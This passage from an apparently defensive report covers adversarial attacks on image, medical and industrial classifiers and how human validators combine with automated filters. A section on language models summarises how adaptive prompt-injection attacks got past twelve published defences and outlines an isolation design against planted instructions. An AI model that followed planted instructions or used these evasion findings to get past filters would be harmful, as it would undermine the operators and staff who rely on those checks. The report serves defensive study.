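| Adversarial training | Engineers add attacked inputs, with the right answers, to the training data | Changes that are larger than those in training, or of another kind |
| Input cleaning | Software blurs, compresses or smooths the input before the model receives it | Changes that survive the cleaning, such as a large sticker |
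| Detector | A second model or a statistical test flags inputs that look manipulated | Inputs that the attacker has also adjusted to fool the detector |
| Certified bound | Software proves that no change up to a fixed size can alter the model's answer | Larger changes |
| Physical-law check | Software tests whether readings obey laws such as the conservation of mass | False readings that agree with one another |
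| Isolation | The system keeps untrusted text away from the part of an agent that can act | False facts in the text |

### Why early detectors failed

The best-known warning about detectors comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

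- **No knowledge.** The attacker tries to fool the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows how engineers built the detector but has no copy of it.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker has a copy and can search for an input that fools the classifier and the detector together.

One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on images of digits when the attacker knew nothing about it. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than without the detector. On colour photographs, the same approach caught 70% of attacks only at a false alarm rate of 40%, even though the attacker didn't know about it.

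Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The designers had mostly measured whether their detectors recognised a fixed set of attacks. An *adaptive evaluation* instead lets the attacker study the defence and attack again. This can show that a defence is broken, but a defence that passes isn't proven sound, because someone may later find a better attack.

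Few real attackers will have a copy of a utility's detector, but they may be able to try more than once. If a detector catches a share *C* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − *C*ⁿ.

With *C* = 0.985 and 50 attempts, the chance is 53%. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. An operator can make learning harder by keeping the detector's scores secret, limiting repeated submissions and investigating runs of blocked inputs.

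### Is it easier to detect an attack than to withstand it?

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than building a classifier that stays accurate under attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) argues that the difference in difficulty is small.

A detector in his sense either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects the image or gives the right label. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects an image and gives the right label for every change up to ε/2. The classifier handles a possibly altered image *z* in two steps:

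1. Give *z* to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects *z*, search the images within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.

Suppose *z* is within ε/2 of the clean image *x*. The search will find something, because *x* itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The label will also be right. If dist(*a*, *b*) is the distance between two images, any image *w* that the search finds satisfies

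dist(*x*, *w*) ≤ dist(*x*, *z*) + dist(*z*, *w*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the detector never gives a wrong label within ε of *x*.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them would imply a far better classifier than anyone had built. In 2019, for example, Miller and others claimed that their detector had 75% accuracy on colour photographs for changes up to a size of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with the same accuracy for changes up to 1.45, but the best known classifier managed 30%. Either the designers had unknowingly made a major breakthrough, or the attacks they tested against were too weak. Tramèr favours the second explanation, because most of the designers hadn't tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke several of the 14.

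The proof doesn't rule out good detectors. The search in the second step would take far too long to run, so Tramèr also assumes that more computing time alone wouldn't produce a much more robust classifier. He gives evidence that the main limit is training data, but says nobody knows for certain. Detection also remains somewhat easier, because a detector can cover changes twice as large as a classifier can. The proof doesn't cover stickers, because it requires a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above. The usual measure for a sticker, which counts adjoining altered pixels, does not.

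The argument also applies only to what a detector can learn from the input itself. A second turbidity meter adds information that the falsified reading lacks, so it gives no reason to doubt checking one meter against the other.

Tramèr is equally sceptical about input cleaning. He counts noise removal and compression among the simple methods that earlier research found ineffective.

### What adversarial training achieves and costs

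Adversarial training looks for the model *f* that minimises the average, over all training examples, of

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), taken over all changes with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

*L* is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. At each step of training, software searches for the change *d* that increases *L* the most, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered input. The attacks therefore get harder as the model improves, unlike a fixed set of attacked images.

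The public leaderboard RobustBench compares such models using a standard combination of four attacks. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, its best model for CIFAR-10 is right on 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, when no colour value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. In other words, the attacks defeat the model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024. (A figure caption in the paper gives a lower maximum of 64%, but this contradicts the paper's own text.)

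The best result is far above the average. The table gives the averages for three image collections, the larger two with 100 and 1,000 categories. The last column compares the models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Images and largest change | Models | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
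| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel argues that researchers rarely report this loss, although a buyer needs to know it to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. At a utility that processes 10,000 images a day, a loss of 7.6 points would mean about 760 more mistakes daily to defend against perhaps one attack a month. The best models lose less accuracy, and the loss might also be smaller on a task with only a few distinct categories. The operator should still measure it on its own images before switching models.

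The protection also weakens quickly as the permitted change grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training had an accuracy under attack of 47% for changes of up to 8 steps, 33% for 12, 22% for 16 and 11% for 32, which is about what guessing among the ten categories would achieve.

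A good score against one kind of change to an input doesn't guarantee a good score against another. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing robustness, argues that tests that measure the size of a change in several ways expose failures that a single measure misses. A camera at a substation fence may have to cope with faint noise, a printed pattern and a dirty lens, so its operator needs separate results for each.

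### What a certified bound guarantees

A certificate replaces a search for attacks with a proof that none exists within a limit. Suppose a simple model computes the score 3*a* − 2*b* from two readings, and an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. The score can then move by at most

3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If the score is 0.8 above the alarm threshold, no permitted change can suppress the alarm. For a neural network, software can track the range of possible values from one layer to the next. The calculated ranges tend to grow wider than the true ones, so the software may fail to certify a safe answer.

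Even an attacker who knows everything about the model can't defeat a valid certificate within its limit, but few answers qualify for one. In results from 2020 that Tramèr cites, a classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 4 steps and 33% at 8. A certified detector from 2021 reached 37% at 8 steps and 32% at 16, almost exactly as his theorem predicts. Newer methods may do better.

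Certificates are of little use against falsified sensor data, because the changes are larger than the certificates cover. A dosing model that set the same dose for turbidities of 4 and 40 units would withstand such an attack, but it would also fail to respond when the river really became muddy.

### Detectors for cancer scans

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. It used three standard attacks, FGSM, PGD and BIM, which use the classifier's internal calculations to decide how to alter each pixel. The table shows how three of the five detectors performed against PGD with a maximum pixel change of 0.004, or about one step out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

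| Accuracy | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier, clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| Cancer classifier, attacked images | 25.6% | 23.9% | 7.65% |
| ResNet detector | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet detector | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest detector | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

People almost never notice noise this faint, so the best detectors can catch attacks that a radiologist would miss. The detectors did worse on even smaller changes, though Joel and colleagues point out that these also do less harm to the classifier.

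But the attacks tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector, so the 100% is comparable to the 98.5% that Carlini and Wagner measured before they gave the attacker any knowledge. Joel and colleagues cite research suggesting that attacks on medical images leave clearer traces inside a neural network than attacks on other images do. An adaptive attacker could try to remove those traces, and this experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

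Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on a mix of clean and attacked scans. The original classifiers were correct about half the time.

| Accuracy on the mixture | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Using both filters worked best only for CT, so a hospital can't assume that adding a second filter will help. The accuracy for detection also leaves out the attacked scans that the detector correctly removed. A hospital would still have to diagnose those patients, probably by repeating the scan.

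The three attacks do not insert or remove tumours, unlike the attack on mammograms described earlier. A detector that recognises faint noise may miss a convincing edit.

### A learning attacker in a mixing plant

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) put industrial detectors through a harder test. In its testbed, two reservoirs fed a mixing tank run by Siemens industrial controllers, and five neural networks monitored the process for intrusions. The attacker was a program trained by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to delay control messages, with separate rewards for disturbing the process and for staying undetected. The delays were meant to slowly wear out equipment and spoil the mixture. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the plant's network.

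The table gives the range of catch rates across the five detectors. The learned attacks are the slow and cautious ones.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% | Not reported |
| Learned, no knowledge of the detector | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Learned, partial knowledge | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Learned, full knowledge | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

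The detectors caught 70% of the attacks from an attacker with no knowledge, but only about half of the alarms in that test were real. If attacks made up half of the test data, the detectors must also have flagged about 68% of the normal data, which is hardly better than guessing. On the same assumption, adversarial training cut the false alarm rate to about 47% without changing the catch rate much. This is an improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a control room.

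Pasikhani and colleagues then combined several defences and averaged the catch rate over different kinds of attack:

| Defence | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Three detectors with averaged scores | 33% |
| The same, with thresholds that adjust to recent conditions | 37% |
| The same, with input cleaning | 39% |
| The same, with adversarial training against a fixed attacker | 49% |
| The same, with adversarial training against an adaptive attacker | 45% |
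| A detector that learns by trial and error, alone | 41% |
| The learning detector, three detectors and adversarial training | 52% |

Adversarial training helped most. Averaging the scores of three detectors apparently didn't help, since the five single detectors caught about 38% on average across the six learned attacks that the paper reports separately, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same conditions. Even the best combination missed nearly half of the attacks, and the comparison doesn't include false alarm rates.

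The attacker's delays, however, had to fit within the controller's operating cycle. In fast machinery or safety systems, a delay of a few milliseconds could be noticeable, so Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in slower processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, which make up much of a water plant's operation.

To do damage, the attack also had to change something physical. In a preliminary test with the researchers' chosen settings, it increased equipment cycles by 7.9% and reduced throughput by 4.1%. The cautious attack put the process about 3% off its targets, and a more aggressive one about 9%. An engineer who compares valve movements and output from month to month might notice the effects of an attack that every detector missed. The wear would already have begun, but fooling a neural network doesn't change the reading on a mechanical counter.

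### Checks against physical laws

A physical-law check uses an equation that the process must obey, such as the water balance in the earlier tank example. On the power grid, the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out. Pasikhani and colleagues didn't test such checks, but they suggest controllers could enforce limits on how fast values change and how long equipment takes to respond.

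An hourly check of the tank would miss any loss within the flow meters' margin of error, which was 3.2 cubic metres an hour. A running total is more sensitive:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*) − *k*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the unexplained loss in hour *t*, *k* is an allowance for ordinary error, and *S*(*t*) is the running total, which starts at zero. Suppose *k* is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 20. A hidden loss of 3 cubic metres an hour adds 2 to the total every hour, so the alarm sounds after ten hours. By then the tank has lost 30 cubic metres and its level has fallen by 0.6 metres.

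This works only if the meters' errors mostly cancel out over time. A meter that always reads slightly high produces the same steady discrepancy as an attack, so the allowance must be larger than any lasting error. An attacker can then hide a loss just below the allowance. A loss of 1 cubic metre an hour lowers the tank's level by about half a metre a day, which a daily look at the tank would reveal.

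Unlike a trained detector, the equation doesn't become weaker when the attacker learns it. Its strength depends on how many of the readings the attacker can change, as in the tank example.

Some readings aren't tied to any others by a useful physical law. A river can carry the same amount of water whether it is muddy or clear, so a false turbidity of 4 units doesn't violate the conservation of mass. A limit on the speed of change would catch a sudden fall from 40 to 4, but not an attacker who keeps reporting 4 while the river turns muddy. The delayed messages in the mixing plant are also hard to catch with a mass balance, because the water still goes where the valves send it. Checking how soon a valve moves after a command would work better against that attack.

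### Filters for language models

Prompt injection defences have followed the same pattern as image detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had originally reported success rates near zero. Two of the 12 deal only with users who try to get forbidden content. The table covers most of the others, which are relevant to a utility whose assistant reads outside documents.

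| How the defence works | Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a second model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Uses a second model to flag suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for repeated actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

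A fixed set of attacks, by contrast, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A utility that relied on that test would have expected these defenses to stop nearly every attack.

People were effective attackers too. More than 500 took part in an online competition. On a selected set of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every task, at least one participant succeeded. This result doesn't show how likely any one attacker is to succeed.

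Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. They allowed plenty of computing power, and when they tested detectors, their automated search received the detector's score after each attempt. Someone who can only email a contractor's report to a utility would learn much less from each failure. The success rates come from different tests, so they don't show that PIGuard, for example, is the best defence.

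The attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a stricter detector would also block many ordinary documents. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A utility could reasonably use one to reduce how many crude attempts reach its staff, as long as nobody treats a document as safe just because it passed.

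### Restricting what an agent may do

Isolation accepts that some planted instructions will get past every filter and tries to make them harmless. Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to read contractors' reports and create work orders. In an isolated design, the work could proceed like this:

1. A language model with no access to other systems reads the report.
2. It fills in a short form with the equipment number, the date and a condition chosen from "sound", "worn" or "cracked".
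3. Ordinary software rejects any form that contains something else.
4. A separate program, which never receives the report's text, creates a work order if the condition is "worn" or "cracked".

If the report contains a hidden instruction to open a valve, the model may well try to follow it, but it cannot open anything, and the form has no field for such a command. Even an attacker who could fool the model 95% of the time would gain no control over the valve.

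The attacker can still make the model record a cracked valve as "sound". The software accepts this permitted answer and issues no work order. Isolation therefore protects much better against unauthorised actions than against false information, and a false entry needs a cross-check just as a false turbidity reading does.

The design also makes the agent less useful. A contractor may describe a problem that doesn't fit the form, and staff must then read the report themselves. Operators may be tempted to add a free-text field or give the reading model access to the maintenance system, and either change could reopen a path for the attacker. Mistakes in ordinary software, such as an account with too many permissions, could do the same.

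*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and others, 2025) argues for building such protection into the system. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested don't include a design of this kind, so their success rates don't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker. A utility would need to test its own version, including the permissions and the software around the model.

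### Speed, volume and consistency

Whatever share of attacks they catch, filters can work at speeds and volumes that people can't. A simple automatic limit can act within a tenth of a second, and a filter can examine every input, whereas a validator has time to review only a few.

A filter with fixed settings gives the same result for the same input throughout a shift, and it doesn't become less likely to raise an alarm after thousands of clean inputs. This consistency also makes it easier to test. Engineers can run each new version on a year of stored inputs and count the false alarms.

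A filter's consistency can also help the attacker. An input that passes a filter once will pass it again, and it may pass at every other utility that bought the same product. But once someone discovers the attack, engineers can update the filter and run it over the stored inputs to find when and where the same attack occurred before.

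## Does a person with a filter do better than either alone?

A utility that puts a human validator behind a filter may catch more or fewer attacks than it would with the filter alone, depending on which inputs each examines and what would happen to a flagged input if nobody reviewed it. Researchers have rarely tested people and AI together under attack. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found nine that dealt meaningfully with people. Most studies that include people test the person and the model separately, so much of the answer has to come from combining those measurements.

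### Two ways to combine them

In the cheaper arrangement, the filter examines every input and the person sees only what it flags. The system stops an attack only if the filter flags it and the person then recognises it:

catch rate = *d* × *h*.

Here *d* is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and *h* is the share of flagged attacks that the person recognises. Since neither can exceed 1, the result can't be higher than *d* or *h*.

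In *double examination*, the filter and the person both examine every input, and either can stop it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent,

catch rate = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*).

In this formula, *h* is the share of all attacks that the person recognises, whether or not the filter flags them. The same person's *h* may differ between arrangements, for example because a flag makes them look harder.

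The table uses a filter that flags 95% of attacks and three different people.

| *h* | Review of flagged inputs | Double examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The two lower values of *h* are the best and worst results of the five radiologists who looked for altered mammograms before training. These values only illustrate the formulas, because the radiologists never worked with such a filter, and a guard or plant engineer might do better or worse.

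Double examination's apparent advantage comes with far more false alarms and hours of work. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 4% of clean inputs and the person wrongly rejects 6%, as both of those radiologists did. If these errors are independent too, reviewing only flagged inputs needlessly stops 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of clean inputs, while double examination needlessly stops 1 − 0.96 × 0.94 = 9.8%. At a utility with 10,000 inputs a day, that is 24 needless stops with review of flagged inputs and 976 with double examination. At two minutes each, reviewing the 400 flagged inputs takes about 13 hours a day, and examining all 10,000 takes 333. Double examination is therefore realistic only for decisions that are few and important, such as updates to a model or a night's pumping schedule.

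### When both miss the same attack

The formula for double examination is too optimistic if the person tends to miss the same attacks as the filter. Let *m* be the share of the filter's misses that the person also misses. The catch rate is then

1 − (1 − *d*) × *m*.

If the person's misses are independent of the filter's, *m* is 1 − *h*. For the person who recognises 71% of attacks, *m* is 0.29 and the catch rate is 98.6%. If *m* is halfway between 0.29 and 1, the catch rate falls to 96.8%. If the person misses everything the filter misses, the catch rate is 95%, and the person has added only false alarms and cost. But a person who easily sees the large stickers that a noise detector ignores will do better than if the misses were independent.

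A radiation therapy accident in the United States in November 1991 shows how two checks can miss the same error. A physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed the treatment machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the chart, and the documents matched because the physicist had used that same chart to program the machine. As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The doctor looked at the chart again and found that it belonged to another patient.

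A third person comparing the printout with the chart would also have found that they matched. The doctor's expectation, which evidently didn't come from that chart, exposed the error. A filter and a validator who both rely on one falsified turbidity reading are in the same position as the physicist and the doctor were before the observer's question.

### What would happen without the reviewer?

A reviewer who catches 67% of attacks can make results better or worse, depending on the default. The table continues the example with *h* = 0.71.

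| What the system does with flagged inputs | Attacks stopped, no reviewer | Attacks stopped, with reviewer | Needless stops a day, no reviewer | Needless stops a day, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks them unless someone releases them | 95% | 67% | 400 | 24 |
| Lets them proceed unless someone stops them | 0% | 67% | 0 | 24 |

If the system blocks flagged inputs by default, the reviewer can only confirm a block or lift it. Even a perfect reviewer can't raise the catch rate above 95%, and every attack the reviewer fails to recognise goes through, but the utility gets far fewer needless stops. If flagged inputs instead proceed with only a warning, all of the protection comes from the reviewer.

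Whether a reviewer should be allowed to lift blocks depends on how much disruption a block causes. With one attack a month, as in the earlier workload example, the reviewer prevents about 11,300 needless stops a month and releases an attack about once every three and a half months, or roughly 41,000 prevented stops for each released attack. Blocking 400 contractor reports a day would halt maintenance, so the utility would probably accept this trade-off. It might not if the flagged inputs were commands to open a large valve and staff could carry out the genuine ones by hand.

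There are also intermediate rules. If two reviewers must agree before the system releases an input, an attack gets through only when both fail to recognise it. With independent misses, the catch rate becomes

0.95 × (1 − 0.29²) = 87%,

and needless stops rise only from 24 to about 47 a day. The cost is up to twice as much review time, and the benefit shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer.

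Another radiation therapy accident, in November 1992, shows what can happen when staff are allowed to clear an alarm without new evidence. A radioactive source stayed inside an 82-year-old patient after her treatment. Three technologists and a physician knew that a radiation monitor had flashed red, but they believed it was faulty, reset it and sent her back to her nursing home. A portable radiation meter was available, but nobody used it. The source remained in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and a medical consultant to the regulator judged that the radiation probably contributed to her death.

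The monitor detected the danger, so a better monitor would not have helped. A rule might have helped if it barred staff from releasing a patient after an alarm until a second meter gave a clean reading. A utility could likewise keep suspect inputs blocked until the reviewer records the result of a cross-check. *h* would then depend on the quality of the separate evidence and much less on whether the reviewer believes the alarm.

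### People and a classifier on the same attacked images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used adversarial training to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and attacked 10,000 test images by changing pixel values by up to 8 steps out of 255. The classifier was right on 73.71% of the attacked images and wrong on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 attacked images and then the clean versions.

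| Who labels the images | Accuracy on the 2,629 images | Accuracy on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0% | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | 44.12% | 85.31% |
| Average person | About 64% | 90.46% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the people and GPT-4 would have been right on all 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Bartoldson and colleagues stated this assumption but didn't test it. If people were wrong on 5% of those images, their overall accuracy would be about 87%.

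The 90.46% is also the most that this classifier and an average person could achieve together. To reach it, the system would have to send the person exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong, and no trigger is that accurate. Still, an output check can clearly help, since people corrected nearly two-thirds of the errors of a classifier that was among the most robust of its time. GPT-4 corrected fewer, even though the attack didn't target it.

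The experiment also gives rare evidence that people and the classifier tend to fail on the same images. People were wrong on about 36% of the images that fooled the classifier. If the two sets of errors were independent, people would also be wrong on about 36% of the images that the classifier got right, which is implausible. Some of the images were hard even without the attack, since the classifier also got 6% of the clean photographs wrong. But the attack contributed too, because people's average accuracy on these images was 25% lower than on the clean versions.

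The attack had changed what many of the images showed. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that too few of the four labellers could recognise the original object. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. An output check doesn't help with such images, because the person will confirm the classifier's mistake.

A more robust classifier may make this problem worse. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research in which attacks built against robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker who can no longer fool the model with meaningless noise has to add features that resemble another object, and people respond to those too. The earlier survey with bird photographs suggests that such changes are also easier to notice. A validator working with a robust classifier may therefore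 notice more easily that a picture is wrong but have more trouble identifying what it originally showed.

The sample was only three people, all from the research team, and they knew they were looking at attacked images. The photographs are also tiny, so an attack can hide or change an object more easily than in a sharp picture of a substation fence. Human and machine errors could overlap less in sharp pictures.

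### What filters and people look for

A person and a filter can judge different things about the same image. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two automatic detectors with 220 online workers, using images from five programs that engineers use to find inputs on which a classifier fails. Each detector used a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images. If the network reconstructed a new image badly, the detector rejected the image as unfamiliar. The workers said what each image showed, or that it showed nothing of the right kind. Two workers judged each image, and the comparison left out images on which they disagreed.

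On average, the detectors agreed with the workers 78% of the time, but the disagreements are more informative.

| Images | Detectors accept | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with altered backgrounds | 35% | 81% |
| House numbers redrawn in black and white | 0–1% | 61% |
| Artificial photographs from a generative model | 100% | 60% |
| Artificial house numbers from a generative model | 100% | 90% |

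The detectors rejected digits on a grey background because every digit in the training data had a black one. People hardly cared about the background, since they could still read the digit. With the artificial photographs it was the other way round. Their textures were familiar to the detectors, but to people some of them were an incoherent patchwork. (That row is based on only 20 images, and the workers agreed on just ten of them.)

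The last row is the most worrying for security. The program started from images of the digit 5, and most of its results passed as genuine house numbers with both the detectors and the people, but only 9% of the images that people accepted still showed a 5. An attacker who changes a number into another plausible number can therefore pass both checks, like someone who adds a convincing tumour to a scan.

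The 78% agreement overstates how well the detectors could replace people, because people accepted most of the images. Riccio and Tonella's counts add up to 914 images on which both workers agreed. The workers rejected 95 of these, and the two detectors rejected only 40 and 29 of those 95. Both detectors accepted every photograph, so their 87% agreement there is just the share of photographs that people accepted.

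These differences help in double examination, since the person and the filter can each catch what the other misses, but they are a drawback when people review only flagged inputs. A detector of this kind would send the validator many odd but readable images and pass the incoherent ones without review. The validator may also clear an odd image because its content is recognisable, even when the oddity was the sign of an attack. An operator could reduce this risk by showing the validator why the filter flagged the image. The study can't provide values for *d* or *h* because its images didn't come from attackers.

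### Lessons from experiments without an attacker

Many more experiments have compared people, AI and the two together on ordinary tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

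Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

| The combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average pair at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

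In the 2024 analysis, the average result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combinations beat both when people were better (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

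The 2026 result deserves some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two also uses just 54 experiments, because most of the others didn't test the AI alone. Without the most unusual results there is still a loss, but it shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. The best reason to believe the general pattern is that the two analyses agree even though they cover different kinds of AI.

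What this pattern means for attacks is less clear. In nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a validator does. But the AI made ordinary errors, and the scores counted every mistake in a task equally. An attack can also change whether the person or the AI is more accurate, since a classifier that beats a guard on clean pictures may be wrong on almost every attacked one, while the guard is right on most of them.

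Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI is right on 99% of clean pictures and 10% of attacked ones, while the guard is right on 95% and 80%. The utility checks 10,000 pictures a day and faces one attack a month. If the guard decides every case alone, the utility gets about 400 more mistakes a day than with the AI alone and avoids an average of 0.7 successful attacks a month. If the guard decides only the 4% of pictures that a trigger flags, the extra mistakes fall to about 16 a day, provided the flagged pictures are no harder than the rest. The meta-analyses therefore support having people decide the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI.

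There is little direct evidence that dividing the work between people and AI helps. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that the division caused the improvement.

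### The figures engineers use for human checks

Safety engineers have long had to quantify how reliably people check things. The best-known source of figures is a handbook that the US nuclear regulator commissioned from Sandia Laboratories, which sets out the "technique for human error rate prediction" (THERP). The draft edition, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), includes tables of the probability that a checker will fail to detect someone else's error, with a separate table for checks on valves. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each and combines them, allowing for the chance that someone notices the error in time.

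The handbook's error probabilities come from plant experience, simulators, military and industrial data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann consider them adequate for comparing equipment or procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. The probabilities apply to people checking for honest mistakes, such as a colleague forgetting to reopen a valve. An attacker who knows the checking procedure can choose a change that it doesn't cover, so the handbook's error rates for checkers can't be used as 1 − *h* for attacks.

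The handbook's treatment of dependence applies better here. It defines five levels, from zero to complete, for how much a failure on one task raises the chance of failure on the next. Two operators at the same panels don't count as two independent checks. Swain and Guttmann also assume that a person doing a daily walk-around becomes less likely each day to notice something unusual. So the first few inspections are the most likely to reveal a falsified gauge, and after that a new inspector is more useful than another round by the same person.

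Multiplying small probabilities can make a chain of human checks look almost perfect. Three people who each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent. Some analysts therefore set a minimum for the combined probability of a miss, whatever the multiplication gives. A utility that claims several reviewers together catch 99.99% of errors should have to explain why one false display wouldn't fool them all.

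In more recent nuclear methods, such figures depend heavily on accurate displays. In SPAR-H, a worksheet method, the basic probability that an operator misdiagnoses a problem is 1%. The analyst multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time, stress and training. If the displays are missing or misleading, the factor is 50, which raises the probability to 50%. The analyst can lower it again if the operator has ample time, but that makes sense only if the operator can use the time to find better evidence.

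Another nuclear method uses decision trees, one of which covers readings that don't match what the written procedure leads the operator to expect.

| Situation | Assumed probability of failure |
|---|---|
| All readings are as the procedure describes | Negligible |
| A reading differs, but the procedure warns of this | 0.3% |
| No warning, but crews have practised this case on a simulator | 1% |
| No such practice, but general training covers it | 10% |
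| None of these | 100% |

These are working assumptions for instrument faults, not measurements of people under attack. General training counts only if it should let operators recognise that this particular reading is wrong, so a new kind of falsification would normally fall in the last row. That is probably too pessimistic for a slow attack at a quiet plant, since all 30 airline pilots in the earlier simulator study noticed the false glideslope. But the pilots could see runway lights and knew an attack was coming. The table still suggests an easy improvement, which is to add a line to the procedure warning that a certain reading may be false and naming the instrument to compare it with.

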